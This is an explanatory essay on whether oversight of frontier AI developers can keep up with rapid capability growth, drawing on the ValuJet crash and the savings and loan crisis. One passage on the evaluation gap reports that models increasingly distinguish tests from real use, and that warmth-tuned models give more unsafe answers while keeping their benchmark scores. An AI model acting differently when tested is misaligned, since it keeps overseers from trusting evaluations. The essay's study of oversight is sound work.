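# Can Oversight Institutions Keep Pace with Very Rapid Growth in AI Capability?

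## What oversight institutions do and why fast growth strains them

An oversight institution's job is to find out what a company is doing, judge whether that is safe and honest, and make the company change course when it is not. Airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers all answer to several such institutions. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, increasingly do too. Oversight institutions tend to grow slowly, hiring when budgets allow and writing rules after long consultation. The companies they check sometimes double in size within a year, and oversight can then fall behind even though nobody decided to weaken it.

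### The layers of oversight and what they need

The innermost layer is the company's own safety function, such as the maintenance inspectors at an airline, the compliance officers at a bank, or the team at an AI developer that tests a model before release. These people operate the company's controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching failures, such as inspections, customer checks and release reviews. The company's safety governance consists of the safety staff, the rules they work under and their rights to make decisions. Nobody knows the product better than the safety staff, but they report to managers who usually want to get it to customers quickly.

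Internal audit is a unit inside the company, independent of management, that tests whether the controls work and reports to the board. At an airline, for example, an internal auditor checks whether aircraft inspections took place and whether anyone acted on the results, but does not inspect the aircraft herself.

The next layer consists of outsiders whom the company hires or lets in, such as the accounting firm that signs its accounts or the evaluators who test an AI model for dangerous abilities. They see what their contract allows, and their main leverage is refusing a signature or publishing a bad result. Regulators form the outermost layer and the only one with public authority. They can demand documents, levy fines, ground a fleet, or impose a growth cap, a limit on a firm's expansion until its controls catch up.

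Every layer needs information, staff, skill and authority, and a shortage of one can cancel out a surplus of the others. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores governments on much the same list. A country does well if its oversight body has a specific mandate, its own money and experts, independence guaranteed by statute, and broad powers to investigate and enforce. For a regulator, these resources together are usually called regulatory capacity.

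Of the things oversight requires, information becomes scarce fastest with distance from the AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that the UK government publishes with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, points out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests. Much of this is never shared outside the company. The companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an outsider who studies the public product may be studying a model the company has already surpassed.

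Authority and organisation can matter more than technical difficulty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares five ways of governing AI and counts on how many of six dimensions each shows strain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices that contain AI, shows strain on one. The governance of AI in criminal sentencing and the EU's AI Act each show it on three, the UK's AI Security Institute on four, and companies' voluntary commitments on all six. Sentencing shows more strain than the FDA even though it has the smallest gap in capability between overseer and system. The paper attributes this to fragmented responsibility in sentencing and a single integrated regime at the FDA. Five cases scored by judgement are limited evidence, but they suggest that speed is not the only cause of strain.

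### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), an essay by Tekla Emborg, applies the idea to AI and notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. The two broad remedies are to speed up oversight or slow down the technology, and both have drawbacks. For instance, the European Commission could widen the scope of a law much faster on its own than through the full legislative procedure, but the change would lose some democratic legitimacy.

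The standard reason for not simply regulating early is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes it as a trade-off in which a technology is easy to shape while nobody yet knows its effects, but hard to shape once the effects are plain, because by then people and businesses depend on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act on thin evidence, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for good evidence.

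The AI Act ran into both sides of this problem. The Commission wrote its first draft in 2021, before ChatGPT, when it was too early to know what the law should cover. The draft dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. By late 2023, when negotiators tried to include the most powerful models, an organised industry was lobbying to keep them out.

### Delay in noticing, deciding and building capacity

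An institution can be slow to notice a change, to decide what to do about it, or to build the capacity to carry out its decision, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

Liu, who writes about robots that run on general AI models, gives an example of how institutions can fail to notice a change. Mobile robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while the workers go on picking and packing. Employment statistics don't change, since everyone still has a job, but the work and the demand for labour do. One can measure the delay in noticing by how often firms report, how old the reports are when they arrive, and what share of the activity they cover. Coverage matters because a regulator that sees only a tenth of the activity can be far behind even if it responds quickly to everything it sees.

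Liu proposes measuring the delay in deciding from when someone verifies a signal to when an institution changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or releases money or other material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as decisions, so much of what governments announce about AI does not meet this standard.

Building capacity comes last and gets the least discussion. (Liu's third lag is instead the time it takes for help to reach the workers and regions that lose out.) A legislature can create a duty quickly, but finding, hiring and training people to perform it takes longer. A young body such as the EU's AI Office must do this while it already has a law to enforce.

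The delays usually run one after another, so they add up. Suppose an institution takes a year to notice a problem, two to decide what to do and one to hire. If the firm it oversees grows 20% a year, the firm will be about twice its original size when the response arrives, and a response planned with some slack will probably be enough. If the firm doubles every year, it will be sixteen times its original size after the same four-year delay.

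### Three kinds of growth

The strain also depends on what is growing. In the simplest case, there is more of the same thing, such as flights, bank customers or transactions. Each new item resembles the old ones, so the old checks still work. The overseer's problem is volume, which more money and staff can solve if they arrive in time.

Growth can also come as larger units, as when an electricity company orders a reactor several times the size of any it has run. The number of reviews may not rise, but a single mistake does more damage, and the new design is further from the experience on which engineers based their rules. Doubling the number of reviewers helps less than one might hope, because they still lack years of operating experience at that size.

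The hardest kind of growth to oversee is the appearance of new abilities that existing tests do not measure. A fully staffed office could review every product and still pass a dangerous one because its tests look only for older dangers. Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between test results and real-world behaviour the evaluation gap. They cite language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after developers tuned them to sound warm. The models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which undermines even well-designed tests.

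AI developers grow in all three ways at once. Their users multiply, the cost of training a leading model has grown an estimated 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and each generation of models can do things its predecessor could not. The staff an overseer hires to keep up with more users may be the wrong staff for dealing with new capabilities.

### A worked example of coverage and backlog

The first kind of growth is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a review office has just enough staff for the 100 products it must review in a year. The work then doubles every year, while the office's capacity grows 20% a year, which most public bodies would consider generous. Coverage is the share of required reviews that the office completes. After *t* years, it equals (1.2 / 2)^*t*, or 0.6^*t*.

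| Year | Reviews needed | Capacity | Coverage | Total backlog | Coverage if new staff train for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 144 | 36% | 336 | 30% |
| 3 | 800 | 173 | 22% | 963 | 18% |

Within three years the office has gone from checking every product to checking about a fifth of them, even though its capacity has grown by 73%. Some 963 products are waiting.

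To hold coverage steady, each reviewer would have to complete 67% more reviews every year (2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67). By the third year, that would be 4.6 times as many as at the start. Good software might make one such increase possible, but repeating it every year would be harder, and it would be tempting to shorten reviews instead and still count them as full ones.

The last column of the table adds a training delay. If recruits need a year before they can review anything, the office always works with last year's staff, and the backlog after three years passes 1,000. Training also takes up experienced reviewers' time. If each recruit needs a quarter of a reviewer's year, an office that hires 100 recruits in year one to match demand has the equivalent of 75 reviewers left, and coverage drops to 37.5%. With only 20 recruits, coverage would have been 47.5%. Hiring 100 does help from the second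 year, but only by stopping the fall in coverage. If the office keeps doubling its staff every year, coverage stays at 37.5% for as long as demand keeps doubling.

Stopping the growth does not repair the damage by itself either. If demand stayed at 800 reviews a year after year three, as it might under a strict growth cap, and capacity kept rising 20% a year from 173, capacity would not overtake demand until year twelve. The backlog would by then have passed 3,900 reviews.

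The same growth strains the other layers, so they catch a smaller share of what this office misses. Suppose four layers choose what to review independently, and each catches every fault in whatever it reviews. With 60% coverage at each layer, fewer than 3% of faults slip past all four. With 36% coverage, 17% do, and with 22%, about 38% do. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since outside auditors and regulators often work from documents that the company's own staff wrote.

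Coverage of 22% may still be adequate if reviewers can tell which fifth of the products carries most of the risk. Tax authorities work this way. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point with a simple model. They define a gap, *G*(*t*), as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, so the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, that a constant gap may already be unsafe, and that nobody has a common unit for the two quantities. Selective checking is a reasonable response to the first kind of growth, but a much weaker one to new abilities, because nobody yet knows which fifth to check.

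### How fast AI capability is growing

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the independent research organisation Epoch AI, is the closest thing to a measure of how fast AI capability is growing. It combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

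Before September 2024 the best score was rising about 6 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and since then the best score has risen about 14 points a year. A step as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take 40 months at the old rate and takes 17 at the new one. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024 and the rates at 8 and 15. The exact figures depend on where the break is placed, but both analyses find that the rate roughly doubled. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record, one every 53 days on average, so about three new record-holders would appear during a six-month review.

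Extrapolating the trend gave a best score of about 168 by mid-November 2026, with a 90% chance of a score between 164 and 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, the top of that range, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The same month, the outside evaluator METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic had about doubled in speed.

Index points do not measure reviews, so none of these figures can be used in the table above, and a high score does not mean a model can do a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard the organisation sets for its staff, including the two at the top of the index. This is somewhat reassuring about how soon AI will replace office workers, but less so for safety evaluators, who have to consider a model's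 best performance as well as its average.

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their own report shows how hard it is to keep up. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, when the best score on the index was about 153. Eleven months later, the best score was 21 points higher, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

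The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and in *The closing window for AI governance* the Centre for Future Generations expected it to be difficult to amend. The EU amended it in 2026, but Liu notes that its main obligations for the high-risk uses it lists (as opposed to AI inside regulated products) apply only from 2 December 2027, over six years after the Commission's first draft.

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models, and China, the EU and the United States began to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well such practices work. They also describe how a new rule can quickly become outdated. Several governance schemes decide which developers must meet stricter requirements by how much computing power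 they used to train a model. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using extra computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

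## ValuJet and the US aviation regulator, 1993 to 1996

ValuJet Airlines was a low-fare carrier based in Atlanta that began flying in October 1993 with two DC-9 jets. By May 1996 it had 52 aircraft. On 11 May, its Flight 592 from Miami to Atlanta caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies and inspects US airlines, had limited ValuJet's growth ten weeks earlier. The fullest account of the case is *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes.

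### Growth by contracting out

ValuJet grew from 2 aircraft to 22 in its first fourteen months, doubling its fleet about every four months. After that the fleet doubled about every fourteen months, close to the yearly doubling in the earlier worked example.

ValuJet contracted out much of the work that older airlines did themselves. Its own mechanics did only routine checks, the most thorough of which were due every 500 flight hours. It had contracts with 21 outside facilities for the rest, three of which did the long overhauls known as heavy maintenance. One of the three, SabreTech in Miami, also relied on contractors. In early 1996, 587 people worked there on three ValuJet jets. Three quarters of them came from labour agencies, and only about a third of the agency workers held a mechanic's licence. Two of the three representatives ValuJet posted at SabreTech to watch the work were also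 contractors.

A senior vice president who joined ValuJet in June 1994 later told investigators that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". Early in 1995, he and the company's president agreed to add only 18 to 21 aircraft a year, but ValuJet added about 26 that year, based on the NTSB's fleet figures.

By February 1996 ValuJet had had three accidents, nine lesser incidents and 46 recorded violations of FAA rules. In one accident an engine broke apart during take-off, and in another a jet landed without its nose gear. Senator William Cohen told a hearing, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996), that an FAA inspector had found a ValuJet aircraft that had made 148 flights while unfit to fly. ValuJet was also making many more flights, so these counts do not show whether the risk per flight was rising. But a high rate would have been typical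 of a young airline. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a study by Congress's audit agency, found that new airlines had higher accident rates on average than established ones, and that FAA policy did not require inspectors to treat the two groups differently.

### What the FAA inspected

The FAA gives each airline a principal inspector for flight operations and another for maintenance. Inspectors from Atlanta and other offices helped oversee ValuJet, but the number assigned to inspect its maintenance hardly changed.

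| Date | ValuJet's aircraft | FAA inspectors in charge of its maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 2 | One |
| December 1994 | 22 | One and an assistant, both also covering a second airline |
| September 1995 | 34 | One and an assistant, both also covering a second airline |
| May 1996 | 52 | One |

From August 1995, ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month. The principal inspector for flight operations had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time testing them. When the maintenance inspector said he was worried about keeping up, the manager of the Atlanta office asked for more staff. The regional office refused because its staffing model indicated that Atlanta might already have too many inspectors in some areas. The model did not account for how fast an airline was growing. The shortage was therefore partly due to how the FAA allocated its inspectors. GAO counted about 3,000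 inspection staff across the agency at the end of fiscal 1996.

The FAA still carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between its certification and the crash. That is a lot for an airline this size, but most of them covered the same few things. FAA headquarters analysed 588 inspections from fiscal years 1994 and 1995. Inspectors looked over a parked aircraft in 226 of them and rode along on a flight in another 141. Only six examined manuals and procedures, five examined workshops, and none examined the airline's programme for checking the structure of its ageing jets. Inspectors also recorded two inspections, totalling ten hours, of a reliability programme that ValuJet did not have.

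Coverage was worst at the contractors. A regional team inspected ValuJet in October 1994 and a national team in September 1995, but neither visited a heavy-maintenance contractor. The FAA's maintenance inspector for ValuJet never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He started one in January 1996 but left within a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who visited about once a week but was also responsible for 30 other businesses. The FAA's database did not link faults at a repair station to the airline whose aircraft it was working on, so ValuJet's inspector might never have heard about anything SabreTech's inspector found.

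### The warnings of February 1996

The national team made 58 findings in September 1995, and 43 of them concerned maintenance. Two recent accidents and an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general prompted the FAA's Aircraft Maintenance Division in Washington to write a paper on ValuJet, which it finished on 14 February 1996. The paper's first recommendation was to consider recertifying the airline immediately, which would have required ValuJet to prove again that it was fit to operate.

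The paper also shows how little headquarters knew about the airline. It listed 17 maintenance contractors but omitted all three that did heavy maintenance. It put the fleet at 34 aircraft, the number in the previous autumn's inspection report, although ValuJet had already reached 48 by the end of 1995. Staff had written the paper from the FAA's database and that inspection report, without examining the airline's maintenance manual themselves.

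It is still unclear who read the paper. The division's manager said he had personally delivered a copy to the deputy director of the FAA's inspection service, who testified that he had not known of it before the crash. A staff member told the Atlanta office the main concerns orally, but neither that office nor ValuJet saw the paper. Representative James Oberstar told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that he would have "hit the roof" if such a recommendation had crossed his desk, and that it never reached the FAA's two most senior safety officials.

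The Atlanta office was meanwhile reaching similar conclusions. On 22 February it began a 120-day special inspection, and on 29 February its three principal inspectors wrote to ValuJet's president that the airline "does not have a structure in place to handle your rapid growth". They also amended ValuJet's operating permissions to list its aircraft and airports by name. According to Lopez in *Flight International*, ValuJet therefore needed FAA approval for any new aircraft or route. The airline cut the number of aircraft it planned to add in 1996 from between 18 and 24 to 14. Neither the FAA nor ValuJet made the restriction public, and ValuJet told the press it was slowing down to "smooth out some rough edges".

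This was a growth cap, which bank regulators have also used. The principal inspector for flying later testified about the previous year's expansion, "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed", because ValuJet was meeting every requirement. In February his office evidently found a legal basis for slowing the airline, but most of the growth had already happened. The cap also did not address the aircraft ValuJet already had or the contractors who overhauled them.

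The special inspection might have made up for that. In the first week of the inspection, ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, compared with about 44 a week in January, and the average number of postponed repairs rose from 12 a day to 58. The most likely explanation is that many faults had previously gone unreported. By 1 May inspectors had carried out 306 inspections and made 131 findings, but they had not visited any heavy-maintenance contractors.

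One reason nobody grounded ValuJet sooner is that each finding looked fixable. The airline answered every finding of the national inspection, and the FAA closed all but two by its deadline. Representative Bud Shuster, who chaired the full committee, said the problems resembled those at virtually every other airline. Even after the crash, the FAA's head, David Hinson, defended ValuJet. FlightGlobal reported that he told a Senate committee on 14 May that "there is no grey area" when the FAA calls an airline safe. The FAA grounded ValuJet on 17 June after a 30-day investigation that included about 2,000 inspections. According to Oberstar, at least 13 of the 34 incidents the FAA cited dated from before the crash.

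### How three organisations failed

The fire started in a shipment of chemical oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' masks in an emergency and become very hot when activated. SabreTech had taken the generators, which were expired but unused, out of ValuJet's MD-80 jets. The instructions called for safety caps to stop them from going off, and mechanics signed cards stating that this step was complete, although nobody had fitted any caps. A stock clerk who wanted to clear the shipping area then boxed the generators and sent them to ValuJet without marking them as hazardous.

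ValuJet was not authorized to carry such goods, but its ramp agents loaded the boxes into the forward hold. That hold was a "class D" compartment, which had no smoke detector because its sealed lining was meant to starve a fire of oxygen, but the generators produced their own oxygen. When investigators set off a similar load in a test, the temperature at the compartment's ceiling passed 3,200°F (about 1,760°C) in under twelve minutes.

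The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly. ValuJet failed to oversee its contractors. Its audit of SabreTech in February 1996 had raised points such as poorly labelled spray bottles and a certificate not on public display, and SabreTech had not replied in writing by the time of the crash. The FAA failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in class D holds.

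The report lists the FAA's poor monitoring of ValuJet and SabreTech, and its weak response to earlier generator fires, only as contributing factors.

### How much of this growth explains

The lack of smoke detectors is the biggest problem for an explanation based on growth, because their effect would not have depended on how fast ValuJet was growing. The NTSB had recommended them in 1988, after hazardous cargo caught fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet. The FAA considered a rule but dropped it in August 1993, eleven weeks before ValuJet's first flight, on the grounds that it would cost over $350 million and give little protection against a fire as severe as one fed by oxidisers. The NTSB concluded that Flight 592 would probably not have crashed if it had been fitted with detection and suppression systems.

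Oxygen generators were a hazard at other airlines too. The FAA knew of five fires they had started between 1986 and 1994, one of which destroyed a DC-10 on the ground in Chicago. After the ValuJet crash, Continental, an established airline, carried generators on a passenger flight without authorisation. The FAA had moved staff from hazardous cargo to security, and its cargo inspections fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995. It had no programme for inspecting shipments from maintenance companies.

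Others blamed the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Cohen told the House hearing that the two duties created an inevitable conflict of interest. Shuster called the issue a red herring, since the law had made safety the FAA's first duty for decades. A wish to protect the industry could help explain why officials vouched for ValuJet after the crash. That wish is less evident before the crash, when the Atlanta office asked for more inspectors and then restricted the airline. The request for inspectors failed because of a staffing formula.

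Contracting out is a better rival explanation, and the FAA had struggled with it for a decade. Its head of regulation, Anthony Broderick, told a Senate panel in 1986 that new airlines were perhaps the biggest problem his inspectors faced, and that their use of contract maintenance was hard to deal with. FAA policy did not require the FAA inspector responsible for an airline's maintenance to visit the contractors who overhauled its aircraft. If ValuJet had stopped growing at ten aircraft, it could still have used SabreTech in the same way, and its inspector still would not have had to visit.

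Extra inspectors might therefore have produced mainly more checks of parked aircraft. The missing inspection needed few people and little time. Nine days after the crash, five inspectors went to SabreTech, and within a week they had found that it had no formal training programme for mechanics. They had also found removed parts without tags and containers of fluid that nobody could identify. The NTSB thought the same scrutiny before the crash might have uncovered these deficiencies.

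Growth explains why the Atlanta office ran short of staff, and largely explains why ValuJet lost track of what its contractors were doing. The case is good evidence that fast growth weakens oversight, but weaker evidence that growth caused this crash, because a smoke detector or a properly labelled box would probably have prevented it.

### Repairs and later audits

The FAA let ValuJet fly again on 30 September 1996, with up to nine aircraft at first and up to six more soon after. The airline used far fewer contractors and began with one DC-9 configuration instead of the eleven it had flown before. The government banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger flights. In June 1997, almost nine years after the NTSB's recommendation, the FAA proposed requiring smoke detection and fire suppression in all class D holds.

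Between June and September 1996, an FAA task force spent 90 days reviewing the agency's own inspections. It recommended watching new airlines more closely for at least their first five years and checking that they had the resources to support their growth. It also called for a staffing model that would respond faster to changes in workload. In the meantime, regional offices were to get guidelines for adding inspectors when an airline suddenly expanded.

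Airlines now had to audit each heavy-maintenance contractor and get the FAA's approval before using it. The FAA's inspectors had to visit these contractors too, but officials told the NTSB that one visit would satisfy the rule. The FAA also followed up poorly on problems. Government Executive's *FAA Recordkeeping Criticized* (1997) describes a GAO review of 172 cases in which the FAA had written to repair stations about problems. A quarter of the files had no reply from the station, and three quarters had no inspector's assessment of whether the station had fixed the problem.

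The largest reform was the Air Transportation Oversight System, in which data on each airline determines what inspectors look at. It responded directly to the lopsided inspections of ValuJet. But AviationPros' *NASIP's Last Gasp* notes that when the system started in October 1998, it covered only the ten largest airlines. These were the airlines least like ValuJet. A year later, the FAA told inspectors to start adjusting their plans for new airlines according to risk. GAO's 2005 report *Aviation Safety* found 16 airlines in the system and 99 outside it. Those 99 were a fast-growing part of the industry, and the FAA had not fully carried out the separate, risk-based process meant for them.

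All the airlines were in the system by 2007. Three years later the Transportation Department's auditors found that the FAA was late in inspecting the airlines' most critical maintenance systems, according to the trade column *Staying Legal* in AviationPros. The auditors also reported that inspectors were struggling to adapt the programme to smaller airlines. *Staying Legal* called the programme a failure.

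## US savings and loans: rapid growth with too few examiners

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) were American lenders that took in household savings and lent most of the money as home mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and also ran the fund that insured their deposits. More than 500 S&Ls failed between 1980 and 1988, and the whole clean-up cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits at commercial banks, gives a thorough official account in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of its history of the decade's banking crises.

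It is hard to know how much extra inspectors would have helped at ValuJet. The S&L crisis provides better evidence on the effect of staffing, because one part of the country lost nearly all its supervisors for reasons unrelated to the firms they supervised.

### What the laws of 1980 and 1982 allowed

Savings and loans (S&Ls) made loans lasting decades at fixed rates but had to pay savers the going rate. When interest rates soared around 1980, S&Ls began to pay out more than they earned. Their capital, which is what a firm owns minus what it owes, fell from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982.

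Congress and the Board loosened the rules, hoping S&Ls could earn enough to recover. A 1980 law began phasing out the ceilings on deposit interest, raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and gave S&Ls more freedom to lend to property developers. A 1982 law removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the value of the property, so an S&L could lend a developer the whole appraised value of a project. Some states went further, and from 1983 California let the S&Ls it chartered invest in real estate without limit. The Board cut minimum capital from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and gave new firms 20 years to reach it. An owner with $2 million could build an S&L with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

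Deposit insurance made these freedoms dangerous. Savers with insured accounts had no reason to care what an S&L did with their money, so even a nearly bankrupt one could attract deposits by offering slightly more interest. The owners kept the profit if its loans paid off, while the insurance fund took most of the loss if they didn't. Economists call this kind of incentive to take risks moral hazard.

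The accounting rules also rewarded growth. The FDIC describes a developer who wants $1 million for two years and would owe $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The S&L lends $1.28 million instead and pays itself the $280,000 out of the loan. It can report the fee as income immediately, although the developer has paid nothing from his own money. An S&L that kept making such loans could hide the older ones that were going bad. Loan fees made up nearly all the net income of the fastest-growing S&Ls in 1983 and 1984.

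### Growth and the number of examiners

S&L assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, compared with about 24% at commercial and savings banks. In Texas, S&L assets grew by 117%.

| End of year | S&L assets ($ billion) | Growth during the year | Insolvent S&Ls (tangible assets only) | Insurance fund's reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 686 | 7% | 415 | 6.3 |
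| 1983 | 814 | 19% | 515 | 6.4 |
| 1984 | 976 | 20% | 695 | 5.6 |
| 1985 | 1,068 | 9% | 705 | 4.6 |

Growth of 56% in three years is about 16% a year, much slower than ValuJet's, but some S&Ls grew far faster. Empire Savings, near Dallas, went from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. Bloomfield Savings in Michigan went from $2 million to $676 million in three years. S&Ls also moved into business that was new to them and their examiners. Home mortgages and other mortgage loans fell from 78% of their assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986, as S&Ls put money into land, construction projects, junk bonds and windmill farms.

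The FDIC gives no yearly count of federal examiners, but its other evidence points to a shortage. The government froze hiring in 1980 and 1981. In 1984 the Board's examiners earned $24,775 on average, while those at the three federal banking agencies earned between $30,764 and $37,900, and S&Ls regularly hired away the Board's experienced examiners. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so they pursued only the strongest cases. California's supervisory staff fell from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. Many S&Ls had switched to federal charters by then, so the smaller staff had less to supervise, but the cut left few people to oversee the remaining S&Ls when the state lifted its investment limits.

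In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), Federal Reserve economists Kandrac and Schlusche found that the number of examinations per S&L held steady nationwide from late 1982 to late 1984. The average S&L's assets grew by nearly half over about the same period, so each examination had far more to cover.

Limits on the Federal Home Loan Bank Board's spending and staffing did not save taxpayers money. The Board's *1983 Annual Report* (1984) explains that the industry paid all of the Board's costs, but that Congress still capped its spending every year. The White House budget office also restricted the Board's pay and staffing as part of the Reagan administration's drive for smaller government.

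The examiners also lacked authority. They checked whether an S&L was following the rules, but until 1987 they could not grade its loans by how likely borrowers were to repay, or require it to set aside money for losses promptly. A separate group, the supervisors, judged whether a firm was sound. They worked for twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the S&Ls owned. According to an earlier version of the study by Kandrac and Schlusche, the industry had lobbied for this split after the Depression because it blamed many failures on examiners having too much discretion. Supervisors sometimes received the examiners' reports months late.

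### From Little Rock to Dallas

The ninth of the twelve districts covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In 1983 the Board agreed to move the district's Home Loan Bank from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better flights. The bank moved that September with only a few months' notice, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned rather than relocate. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors to oversee almost 500 S&Ls. Later in the crisis, three S&Ls per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

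The examiners worked for Washington and fewer of them left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per S&L in the district fell by 28% over the following year, and many of those that took place lasted only part of a day instead of the usual several days. In fiscal 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. The budget office then ordered staff cuts, and the district needed an exemption before it could recruit more examiners. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

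This was a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for some firms and not for others in a way that resembles a deliberate trial. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered S&Ls in the ninth district with those in the rest of the mainland United States, from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. All of them faced the same federal rules on capital and lending. The model, in simplified form, is:

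Risk = *γ* × (ninth district, after the move) + firm effect + date effect + controls

Risk here means the share of a firm's assets in commercial property loans, development loans and property subsidiaries. The firm effect removes lasting differences between S&Ls, and the date effect removes shocks common to all of them, such as a change in interest rates. The controls cover local conditions such as unemployment and the size of the oil industry. After these adjustments, *γ* measures how much more the risky share rose in the ninth district than elsewhere. The method assumes that without the move the two groups would have changed in parallel, as they had in the year before it.

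The share of assets in risky investments rose 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points more in the ninth district than in other districts, depending on the controls. That is a large change for firms whose share was just under 10% at the end of 1982. The gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. S&Ls in the district also grew 15% to 21% more than the others over roughly two years. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Their core capital fell by about one percentage point relative to other districts.

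In early 1986, the Board brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks. Many S&Ls had their first full examination in two or three years. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the outside staff arrived, even though they knew nothing about the local firms.

The long-run damage is harder to measure, but Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. As a share of the failed firm's assets, failures in the ninth district also cost the insurance fund at least 30 percentage points more than failures elsewhere. Delay seems to be part of the reason, since S&Ls that failed in the district were two to three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to be below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed.

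### Other explanations for the ninth district's losses

The oil-fuelled property boom in Texas and Louisiana and the later collapse in prices do not seem to explain the effect. Kandrac and Schlusche also find it when they compare S&Ls in Arkansas, which produced little oil, with those in neighbouring Missouri, a similar state in another district. Dropping Texas barely changes their main result. Commercial banks in the ninth district could make the same kinds of property loans but had different supervisors, and their lending did not become significantly riskier than that of similar banks elsewhere.

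In conference slides that share the paper's title, the finance scholar Asaf Manela (2018, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*) called the main finding "quite convincing" but raised several doubts. Five states are a large area, and something else could have happened there at the same time. He suggested state-chartered S&Ls as a better comparison, although most of those also had federal insurance and so had lost the same supervisors. He also suggested comparing firms on either side of the district's border, which would be a stronger test.

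Manela also pointed out that the results on failures compare S&Ls that failed in the ninth district with those that failed elsewhere, without the before-and-after comparison. Regional differences are therefore more likely to distort these results. Commercial bank failures in the district were not unusually expensive, which is also some evidence against a regional explanation. But S&Ls were more heavily invested in property than most banks, so a property crash could have hurt them more. The estimates of riskier lending and faster growth are therefore more reliable than the $5.4 billion figure.

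His last doubt was whether the effect is specific to a crisis, when managers close to ruin have little to lose. Kandrac and Schlusche found no sign that S&Ls with less capital reacted more strongly, which suggests that desperate firms are not the only ones that take more risk when unsupervised. The version they published in 2021 has the same main findings. Hirtle and Kovner (2020) reviewed the broader research in *Bank Supervision* and also concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, though researchers agree less about its costs.

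### Fast loan growth at other banks

Poor performance also tends to follow fast loan growth outside a crisis, at banks with a full staff of examiners. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why does fast loan growth predict poor performance for banks?*, studied 664 larger US banks from 1972 to 2013. Each year they sorted the banks into four groups by loan growth over the previous three years. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing group returned 7.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest. Adjusting for differences in risk and style reduced the gap to 4 to 5 points a year.

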